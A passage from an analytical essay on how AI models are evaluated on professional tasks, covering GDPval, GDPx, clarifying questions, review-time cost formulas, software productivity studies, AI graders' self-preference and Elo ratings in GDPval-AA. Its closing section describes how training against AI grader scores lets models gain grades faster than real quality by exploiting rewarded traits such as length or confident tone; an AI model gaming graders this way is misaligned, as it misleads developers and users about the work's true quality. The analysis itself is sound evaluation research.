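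Opus 5.5 did less well with a separating couple who asked how to divide their retirement accounts. It told them they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge AI presents this plan as based on an unverified assumption. A human adviser could have asked the couple first.

### Low scores by design

SemiAnalysis's GDPx test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. If each task counts as solved or unsolved, the standard error of the top score is about 2.3 points, so the test can't reliably rank these three. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the November post that launched the test, calls GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models because OpenAI designed it before AI agents became common.

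GDPx is also not a neutral sample of professional work. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, so low scores are partly by design. Nearly every model scored exactly zero on their finance and law tasks, which shows that the tasks are hard but not whether any model came close. Safety filters, which sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology or alignment, also lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra.

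Several companies behind these tests have a commercial interest in showing where models fall short. SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 specialist data companies, which presumably hope to sell AI developers the means to improve their models. Surge AI offers training services, ready-made data and access to experts, and has advertised its training work on NVIDIA's Nemotron model. Artificial Analysis sells benchmarking, so it needs tests that the leading models haven't already mastered. OpenAI, which made GDPval, sells models and so has an interest in showing that they perform well. These interests don't make the results false, but they give each organization a reason to prefer certain tasks and headline figures.

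How a test turns criteria into a score can matter as much as the work itself. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports two figures for APEX-Agents: the average share of criteria that an agent meets, and the share of tasks on which it meets them all. To see how far apart two such figures can be, suppose that each task has 20 criteria and that a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

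| Share of criteria met | Tasks with all 20 met | Tasks with at least 19 met (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 98% | 67% | 94% |

A model that meets 90% of the criteria would therefore complete only 12% of the tasks perfectly. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same deliverables, so the share of perfect tasks is higher. Strict scoring makes sense for a tax return, where one wrong figure can be expensive. But it also lowers scores, so the gap between GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and the 3% on AA-Briefcase or 10.8% on the tax test doesn't measure the effect of missing context alone.

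### Do models ask?

A model that answered a GDPval request with a question would have no deliverable to submit, and would lose. The prompt that Patwardhan and colleagues wrote to improve GPT-5's results included an instruction to produce something as close to a complete solution as possible, even if the model couldn't fully finish the task. Professionals often do the same and state their assumptions, because a question takes up the client's time. Asking is worth it when:

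chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If there is a 20% chance that the client wants a different format and changing it would take an hour, guessing adds 12 minutes of work on average, so it is better to ask a question that takes two minutes. If the change would take only five minutes, guessing adds one minute on average, and the model should go ahead without asking.

Most models rarely ask questions, even when they can. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some of their requirements unsaid. These gaps were concentrated in tasks where the user wanted information instead of an action. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. When the user wanted an action and asked to review it first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, but mostly just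 to confirm the action.

Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 the models asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements. Models can do better when the gap is obvious. In one example from *AM-Bench* (2026), which removes the goal or other details from a task, a GPT model told to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to save the results and what structure the file should have.

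Researchers have had some success in training models to ask questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so the paper also reports how often the agent correctly judged whether to ask, across both vague and clear instructions. It did so 83.95% of the time, and other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially on this second measure. For *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers trained a model to question a simulated user before a coding agent started work. The model matched GPT-5's performance, at 36.8%, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by concentrating on relevant questions that the user could answer.

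The evidence on whether clarifying questions improve the work is mixed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that incomplete requests lower agents' performance and that clarification recovers part of the loss. In *PersonaCUABench*, four models scored higher in cases with a question than in cases without one on the same tasks, but five scored lower. The simulated users' answers may partly explain the lower scores. Of these answers, 78% added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

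Simply allowing questions in GDPval would therefore probably help current models less than one might expect. A professional who knew what to ask would gain more, so the one-shot format may hide part of the experts' advantage. However, the experts' reference deliverables may already have benefited from earlier feedback.

### A second draft

Feedback demands less of the model than asking does, because the client points out what is wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a legal brief that needs revising after a client has commented on it. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't test this, but they modelled something similar when they estimated how much time AI could save. A professional reviews the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, tries again. If every attempt has the same chance of success *w*, then:

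chance of success within *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ

At the 39% win rate the team uses for GPT-5, at least one of three attempts would succeed 77% of the time. In a footnote, the team argues that this underestimates the model, because the professional would adjust the request to fix the errors and the win rate would probably rise with each attempt. This is plausible, but the team assumes it rather than showing it.

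The formula could also overestimate how much retrying helps, because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 39%, but at least one of three attempts would succeed on only 62% of tasks. Feedback may not help much with the difficult half. The agents that tried to write publishable research papers received plenty of criticism, but responded to objections about the study design by adding caveats.

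In a one-shot task, a model can still revise its work before submitting it. Artificial Analysis reports that on AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 inspected images of its files 21 times per task on average, Claude Opus 4.8 12 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about 0.1 times. The two Claude models also had the highest presentation ratings. By inspecting its slides, a model can notice that a chart runs off the edge, but it can't find out that the client wanted a different chart.

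Some tests include conversations but don't ask the model to revise a finished file. Scale Labs reports that about 30% of PRBench's questions have several turns, with context building across them. This is closer to a consultation with a client, but the model still writes an answer rather than revising a spreadsheet or contract that someone has returned with comments.

### The case for asking once

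A strong advantage of one-shot tasks is that every model gets the same information. If one model asks the golf club who is eligible for a booking and another doesn't, they are then working on different tasks. If the first model's procedure is better, the grader can't tell whether it writes better procedures or got more help from the client. Artificial Analysis lists identical conditions among its testing principles, and the standard starting files in AA-Briefcase serve the same purpose. These files make the projects less realistic, because employees have to work with their own earlier mistakes, but they prevent poor work in one week from dragging down a model's score on every later task.

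A one-shot test is also easier to repeat. Anyone can give next year's model the same request and files, but a client might answer the same question differently by then. Even simulated clients add noise, as the contradictory answers in *PersonaCUABench* show.

Interaction would also require much more human work. GDPval already takes about 2,000 hours of grading per model, and comparing a second set of deliverables after one round of revision would double that. Somebody would also have to write feedback on the 660 first drafts. If this took 109 minutes per draft, the average time graders spent when they first assessed a task, it would add almost 1,200 hours.

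OpenAI said at GDPval's launch that it planned more interactive versions. OpenAI could keep conditions equal by preparing the interaction in advance. In the golf club task, the writer could leave out the eligibility rule and give it, in the same words, to any model that asked. After the first draft, every model could receive the same change request, such as adding a section on cancellations. A human expert would need to start from the same incomplete request and follow the same rules. Even a trial with one task per occupation would give an early sign of whether models or professionals gain more from a second draft.

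## What do the scores say about time, cost and output in real work?

GPT-5 completed GDPval's gold tasks 90 times as fast as the experts and at 1/474 of the cost. These ratios cover only producing a deliverable, which someone must still check. When Patwardhan and colleagues added the time for checking the work and redoing what fell short, the speed advantage dropped to 1.12 times.

### Try, check, redo

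In their calculation, a professional gives the task to the model and reviews the result. If it is good enough, the job is done. Otherwise the professional does the whole task by hand. The expected time per task is:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*H* is the time an expert needs without AI, 404 minutes on average. *M* is the model's own working time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5. *R* is the review time, 109 minutes. The team uses the win rate *w*, 39% for GPT-5, as the chance that the work is good enough. This gives:

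4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Dividing 404 minutes by 360 gives the 1.12. The professional saves 44 minutes per task, or 11%. The cost calculation works the same way. At median wages, the expert's time costs $361 per task and the review costs $86, while GPT-5 costs about 76 cents. The expected cost is $307, so the expert's $361 is 1.18 times as much.

Trying the model saves time only if *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* is less than *H*, which means that:

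*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H* = 113.5 / 404 = 28%

Below that win rate, the professional would finish sooner by working without the model. The table applies the formula to the four models in the paper and to GPT-5.2 Thinking, in the last row. OpenAI published only that GPT-5.2 Thinking was "more than 11 times" as fast as the experts, so *M* is at most 37 minutes. The row assumes that reviews still take 109 minutes.

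| Model | Speed without review | Win rate used | Expected time | Speed with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327 times | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 186 times | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 161 times | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 90 times | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 times | 70.9% | 263 minutes | 1.5 times |

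The models rank in opposite orders in the two speed columns. GPT-4o produced its files fastest, but a professional who relied on it would have lost an hour per task because nearly all of its work needed redoing.

As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, rising from 30% with GPT-5 to 41% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Even a model that won every comparison at GPT-5's speed would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing each deliverable would still take 109 minutes.

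If the professional instead keeps retrying until a version is good enough, the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. For GPT-5 this falls to 291 minutes, 1.39 times as fast as working alone. The break-even win rate is still 28%, and for models below it, retrying takes longer than trying once. With GPT-4o, retrying reduces the professional's speed to 0.46 times that of working alone.

### How sturdy is the 1.12?

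The result depends heavily on inputs that GDPval didn't measure directly. Each row below changes one of them for GPT-5:

| Assumption | Expected time | Speed with review |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| Only clear wins (35.5%) are good enough | 374 minutes | 1.08 times |
| All work that experts did not rate unfit (82%) is good enough | 186 minutes | 2.2 times |
| Review takes half as long | 305 minutes | 1.3 times |
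| Review takes twice as long | 469 minutes | 0.86 times |
| Fixing rejected work takes half as long as starting over | 237 minutes | 1.7 times |

The paper's definition of *w* excludes ties, although its values for *w* seem to include them. Including ties makes little difference for GPT-5, which had few of them. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, counting only clear wins lowers the speed-up from 1.5 to 1.16 times. Including ties makes more sense, since a professional has no reason to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

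The formula needs the chance that the professional would accept the work, which neither rate measures. The re-rating of GPT-5's losses suggests that this chance is much higher than 39%, because many losing deliverables were usable. The 82% in the table is the most favourable estimate, as it treats every win and tie as usable. In this respect, the published figure probably understates the time the model saves.

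The review time is harder to judge because it comes from graders who were comparing deliverables. They had to learn the task, read at least two deliverables and justify their verdict in writing, so somebody reviewing a single deliverable for a familiar client could be quicker. But graders also had the expert's version, which makes omissions easier to spot, and they could pick a winner without finding every error. A professional who has to sign the document may also need to recalculate the totals and look up the sources. With GPT-5, the saving disappears if review takes more than 153 minutes.

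The formula also assumes that the review always gives the right answer, but a reviewer will sometimes redo good work and sometimes approve bad work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out catastrophic mistakes, which can be far more expensive in some fields than in others. GPT-5 saves $54 per task, so an extra loss of $5,400 on one task in a hundred would cancel the saving. Some errors in a contract would cost much more than that, though most errors in a concierge's procedure would cost much less.

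Using averages can also overstate the time saved, because models in 2025 won more often on short tasks, where there is less time to save. Suppose that half of the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, so the average is still 404, and that the model wins 50% of the short ones and 28% of the long ones. The average win rate is still 39%, but the expected time rises from 360 minutes to 393, and the speed-up falls to 1.03 times. A professional could avoid some of this loss by trying the model only on tasks where it tends to succeed.

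The calculation includes review of the model's work but not of the expert's, which favours the human side because supervisors commonly check experts' work too. If every human deliverable also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's advantage would rise to 1.2 times.

### Pricing the work that wins

Zeinali and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, used expert comparisons to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. They ran five openly available models on the 220 gold tasks and compared each output with an expert's deliverable. An output that won or tied received the full price of the expert's work, which is the expert's recorded time multiplied by the occupation's median wage. An output that lost received nothing. They then subtracted the cost of running the model and divided by the energy used:

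net value per joule = (value of wins and ties − running cost) / energy

GLM 5.2 earned $74.19 per task on average and cost $1.92 to run, a net value of $72.27. It used 0.43 megajoules, about as much energy as four hours of active laptop use, so it produced $168 of net value per megajoule. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B produced 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of the energy. An office with a fixed amount of energy would therefore get more value from Gemma, if it had enough suitable tasks.

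The results also show how loosely a win rate is tied to value, even when the value comes from the same verdicts:

| Category of occupation | Win-or-tie rate | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 96% | $54 |
| Computing and mathematics | 80% | $186 |
| Architecture and engineering | 69% | $205 |
| Production | 40% | $122 |

GLM 5.2 lost most comparisons in production and almost none in personal care, yet it produced more than twice as much value per task in production, because those tasks take an expert longer and the wage is higher. These dollar figures are rough, since the table has only five to ten tasks per category.

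This net value is closely related to GDPval's cost formula, which can be rearranged to give the saving per task from trying the model as *wH* − *M* − *R*. Zeinali and colleagues calculate *wH* − *M* in dollars and leave out the review cost, *R*. Subtracting GDPval's $86 for review would turn GLM 5.2's $72 gain into a loss of about $14. The comparison is crude, because the two papers weight the tasks differently and reviews of quick tasks should be cheaper, but it shows that the omitted review cost is as large as the gain.

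Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with an expert's deliverable "does not establish absolute task quality or realized economic savings", and they list expert review, coordination, liability and adoption among the costs that future research should estimate. Their main verdicts also come from an AI judge.

*H* is also uncertain, because GDPval's 404 minutes is an average of experts' estimates, not recorded times. Combining the category figures in *Joules-to-GDP* gives an average recorded time of about 3.2 hours for the tasks that GLM 5.2 won or tied, less than half of GDPval's average. Some of the difference could be because the model won on shorter tasks. But if experts do work that much faster than they estimate, there is less time to save, and the break-even win rate is higher than 28%.

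The paper's most useful measurement may be how long experts took with and without AI. For each task, Zeinali and colleagues had one deliverable from an expert working alone and another from an expert who used AI. By their weighting, the experts who used AI took about 23% less time, including the time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That is a measured speed-up of 1.3 times, whereas GDPval's formula can only predict one. Different people produced the two sets of deliverables, so differences in skill could have affected the gap.

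GLM 5.2 matched assisted experts' work about half as often as it matched unassisted experts' work. Comparing it with assisted experts cut its net value per joule by 70%. When the team ran each task four times and required at least three wins or ties, the value fell below the cost of running the model. A win rate against unassisted experts therefore overstates what full automation would add in an office where people already use AI.

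### Doubling output at a software company

The best field evidence comes from software development, because developers' tools record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product.

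The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed over those months, so to isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. This design is called a staggered difference-in-differences because developers adopted the tools at different times. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and rose further as they gained experience.

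The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so busy periods may lead to heavy AI use as well as result from it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company set no limits on AI spending, so they regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

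Review became the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

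GDPval's cost formula assumes that a person carefully reviews every deliverable. This company is an example of what can happen when work arrives faster than people can check it. Skipping reviews lowers *R* and increases the saving the formula calculates, but the formula doesn't count the cost of any additional faults that get through.

There is no sign so far that quality collapsed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by noticeably more bug fixes than feature work. The added pull requests were also larger than before, so developers probably didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But these checks would not detect outages or hard-to-maintain code, and He and colleagues say the checks do not show the value of the added code.

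### More code, few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of getting code to customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with another who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without the researchers knowing.

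They estimate the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

| Output | Increase with all three generations |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which human work such as reviewing and launching limits how much use anyone can make of the extra code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage where both count equally, this corresponds to:

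output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the AI-assisted input and *h* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *x* raises output by only 21%, and an unlimited supply of *x* raises it by at most 26%. The equal weights are only an example, but other weights would also put a ceiling on output. A law firm that can draft ten times as many contracts faces a similar limit if its partners still have to negotiate each one.

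The team then examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. More of them failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or customers take time to discover new apps, and it isn't clear from the data which explanation is right.

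The percentages are averages of each developer's change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, so total output rose by less than the average percentages. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

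### Consultants, analysts and managers

Software is an unusual case, with mature AI tools and a clear sequence of steps. Demirer and colleagues report that most research on AI and productivity, in fields including customer support, law, consulting and writing, finds gains of 15% to 50%, largely with early tools. Exceptions include a randomized trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI.

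In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested whether better models make people more productive. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 AI models or with none. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or assessing vendor contracts, took about 26 minutes each. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

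Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and base earnings per minute by 81%. The benefit was much larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that required several steps with other software. Each additional year of model progress cut time per task by about 8%. By comparison, GDPval's cost formula implies that time per task fell by 22% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about 15 months apart. The tasks differ too much for a direct test, but people's measured gains grew more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

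GDPval scores a model working alone, and in Merali's experiment gains in that kind of quality did not carry over to the work people handed in. The models' own output improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of the work people produced with them stayed flat from one generation to the next. Merali concludes that people aim for a certain standard and stop there. His bonus may have encouraged this, since participants earned no more for a 7 than for a 5. They also had only a text-based chatbot with few tools, so newer agents might help them more.

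Faster tasks also free up only part of a working day. If a share *s* of someone's time goes on tasks that AI makes *k* times as fast, the share of the day saved is:

time saved = *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

A worker who spends a quarter of an eight-hour day on such tasks and does them 1.5 times as fast saves 40 minutes. OpenAI reports that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user says AI saves 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is believable, but it is the users' own estimate, published by the company that sells the product, and it doesn't include what they did with the time.

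### Does a higher score predict better results at work?

No published study appears to have correlated expert-preference scores with workplace results such as output, errors or revenue, so GDPval's predictive validity is unknown. The field studies show that AI can raise some kinds of output, but none tests whether a model that scores 10 points higher on GDPval raises output more.

The closest research correlates test scores with other test scores. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) built new benchmarks for individual occupations and found that their scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. This is some evidence that the tests measure related abilities, but both could misrepresent real work in the same way. The paper also compared the tasks on which AI could save time with actual use of Claude. Potential use exceeded actual use in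 every major group of occupations, so even an accurate measure of capability would be a poor guide to how much time people currently save.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all of 12 benchmarks, including GDPval as an Elo rating. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a distinct group. A richer statistical description predicted scores on those four slightly better than a single measure of general ability did. These predictions cover only benchmark scores, and Zhu places economic impact outside the study's scope.

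Zhu also found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores, so a correlation between the scores and anything else that grew over the same period could be mistaken for predictive validity. For example, GDPval scores and the number of pull requests at He and colleagues' company both rose throughout 2025 and early 2026. The two would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated.

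Comparing occupations within a single month would avoid the trap, but the scores for occupations are imprecise. Random error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

With five tasks each, an occupation's score has a standard error of about 15 points. If true win rates also vary by about 15 points between occupations, the scores have a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.6 between the scores and a workplace measure would then appear as 0.42, or lower if the workplace measure is also imprecise.

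An experiment like Merali's would give a clearer answer. An employer could randomly assign staff to models with different GDPval scores, then record how long their work takes, how much of it supervisors send back and what errors appear in the following months. As a cheaper first step, OpenAI could grade Merali's 13 models on GDPval and compare their scores with the time and quality gains he measured. Thirteen models are too few for a precise estimate, but they might be enough to show whether the relationship is strong or close to zero.

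## What changes when models grade the work and are trained on the grades?

A GDPval comparison takes an expert over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours. At the project's minimum rate of $40 an hour, that costs at least $79,000. A developer testing a dozen versions of a model before release can hardly pay that much for each one, and training needs far more verdicts than testing. Grading 100,000 deliverables during training, at an hour each, would take one expert about 50 years of full-time work. Developers and testing firms therefore use AI models as graders. AI graders make different mistakes from people, and a model trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit those mistakes.

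### OpenAI's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues based their automated grader on GPT-5 at high effort and trained it to compare deliverables as a professional would. It receives the request, the reference files, a rubric and two deliverables, and picks the better one. Experts trained in rubric writing draft the rubrics, and someone from the task writer's occupation reviews them. A model then proposes refinements, and an expert checks every revision.

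The team marked 12 gold tasks as ungradable, and three of them are software development tasks that require languages other than Python. The automated grader can therefore score at most two of the five tasks for software developers, who have the third-largest total pay of the 44 occupations.

On the remaining tasks, the automated grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for two experts. Both figures leave out samples on which the automated grader hit a system error. The five-point gap looks small, but it widens after correction for chance. For the illustrative model that wins 38% of its comparisons, ties 10% and loses 52%, chance agreement is about 51.5% and the experts' corrected agreement is 0.40. The automated grader's is lower:

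expert and automated grader: (65.7 − 51.5) / (100 − 51.5) = 0.29

By this measure, the automated grader's agreement beyond chance is about three quarters of the experts'. The calculation assumes that the grader gives wins, ties and losses in the same proportions as the experts, but the result would be almost the same if the grader never gave a tie.

The gap can also be expressed as an error rate. If experts pick the worse deliverable 18% of the time, as in the earlier error model, and the automated grader errs independently at rate *a*, then:

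agreement = 0.82 × (1 − *a*) + 0.18 × *a*

An agreement of 65.7% implies that *a* is about 26%. Three experts can also correct some of each other's errors, whereas the automated grader would probably repeat most of its errors if it were run three times.

Agreement with individual experts may understate how well an automated grader reflects the profession's view. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested an automated grader on German tax law, where human graders disagreed substantially about individual statements. The automated scores for 59 statements had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the experts' average. Patwardhan and colleagues could check for a similar effect by comparing their automated grader with the majority of the three experts who judged each sample.

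### A preference for familiar work

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the automated grader agreed less with experts about OpenAI's strongest models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies. They connect this to research showing that AI models often favour their own responses.

Lower agreement with the experts doesn't by itself show whether the automated grader was too generous to OpenAI's models or too harsh. Comparing each model's win rate under expert and automated grading would settle this. The direction matters because OpenAI may have used its automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, to judge the win-or-tie rates it published for its own models in 2026. It hasn't said who judged them.

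*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of AI graders for a dental hygiene coach, reviews earlier research on graders' bias toward their own text. Models recognize and favour text they wrote, but later work linked this preference to the text's familiarity as well as its authorship. A grader from another company may therefore share some of the bias, because models trained on similar material find similar prose familiar. The review also describes two small AI graders that gave highly repeatable verdicts but correlated only weakly with human raters. It cites evidence that a panel of small models from different families can match human opinion better than one large model.

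AI graders match experts more closely when the questions are narrower. For *PRBench* (2025), Scale AI's test of finance and law, two experts and several models checked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met individual rubric criteria on 101 tasks. Chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.60 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.59. The best AI graders therefore matched the experts when given a written criterion to check. On GDPval, the automated grader also has to decide how much each merit counts, and it did not match the experts.

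Changing the grader can also change what a GDPval score measures. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance on tasks to predict how long the tasks take people, had Gemini 3 Pro score GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 as a success. A 4 allows minor mistakes in the files. The grader never saw the human expert's version, so the paper calls its scores at best a proxy for expert preference.

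### How GDPval-AA works

The most widely published GDPval results now come from GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis. It uses OpenAI's 220 gold tasks but compares AI models with each other. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with an Elo rating of 1428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

The current version, v2.1, has a panel of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis describes the procedure as follows:

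1. Each model attempts every task once, as an agent with up to 250 turns and tools for running code, searching the web and viewing images.
2. Software pairs two models' submissions for the same task and labels them A and B at random, because judges can favour whichever comes first.
3. One judge from the panel receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which submission responds better to the task. Gemini handles any task that involves audio or video.
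4. A statistical model converts the verdicts into ratings.

Each model's first comparisons are spread evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. Later comparisons mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are more informative. This resembles the adaptive pairing that caused problems in school assessment, but an AI model is probably compared far more often than a pupil's essay, so a few lucky early wins should matter less.

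### What a rating means

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a comparison:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

*R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the two ratings, and a tie counts as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. Expected scores depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave them the same.

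Version 2.1 also allows for unreliable judges. It uses a method called Crowd-BT, which in its standard form gives each judge a quality *η*, the chance that the judge reports the stronger side as stronger. If A has a probability *p* of being better, then:

chance that the judge picks A = *ηp* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *p*)

With a *p* of 64% and an *η* of 90%, the judge picks A 61% of the time. The rating gap is based on the 64% rather than the 61%, which corrects for random errors that would make models look more alike than they are. The method can't correct for a taste that all three judges share, because their verdicts are its only evidence of quality.

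Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these ratings in late November 2026. The last column applies the formula to Claude Opus 5.5's lead over each model.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Opus 5.5's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 | – |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | ±25 | 51% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 | 54% |
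| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 | 55% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1809 | ±24 | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | ±24 | 68% |

The top five entries are too close to rank with confidence. Scores also depend on the effort setting, since Fable 5.2 scored 77 points lower at its second-highest level than at its highest. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although OpenAI wrote the tasks and one of its models is on the panel.

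Even a modest self-preference could reorder the top of the table. Suppose that Claude Opus 5 picks Anthropic's models 10 percentage points more often than it should and judges a third of their comparisons. Their overall score then rises by 3.3 percentage points, or about 23 Elo points in an even contest. First and third place are 10 Elo points apart. Artificial Analysis checked for self-preference in a legal test with a similar panel and found minimal bias, but its description of GDPval-AA includes no result from such a check.

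### The missing human

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 on the GDPval-AA scale, so readers could treat a model's points above 1000 as its lead over the experts. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 and GPT-5.5 had 1531. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5's 531-point lead implies an expected score of 95.5% against the human deliverables.

OpenAI had reported a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for the same model in April. That rate counts ties as full wins, so counting them as half would make it even lower, and the two results are at least 10 points apart. Different agent software could explain some of the gap. The Elo figure may also be an extrapolation, because a rating can depend on a chain of comparisons in which GPT-5.5 beats a weaker model that beats the human. AI judges may also score the human's writing lower because it is less familiar to them than the model's,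 and adding judges from more companies wouldn't fix this.

Version 2.1 dropped the human reference point. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and compares only submissions from AI models. Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means that the judges should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time, before any allowance for judge error. It doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is 866 points better than an expert. The difference between its rating and Fable 5's 1818 from June doesn't measure progress either, because the two ratings are on different scales.

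A change of judge is another reason to be cautious about trends in scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores on its overall Intelligence Index rose slightly, while the ranking of models stayed largely the same. Rankings from AI judges therefore seem less sensitive than scores to a change of judge.

### What training does to a measure

Suppose that a deliverable's grade and its real quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. A developer has a model produce several versions of each deliverable and keeps the one with the highest grade. The table shows the average gains, in standard deviations:

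| Versions per task | Gain in grade | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Quality improves, but only half as fast as the grade, so the grade increasingly overstates quality. A deliverable's grade was an unbiased guide to its quality before selection by grade, but afterwards a high grade partly reflects other things the grader rewards, such as length or a confident tone.

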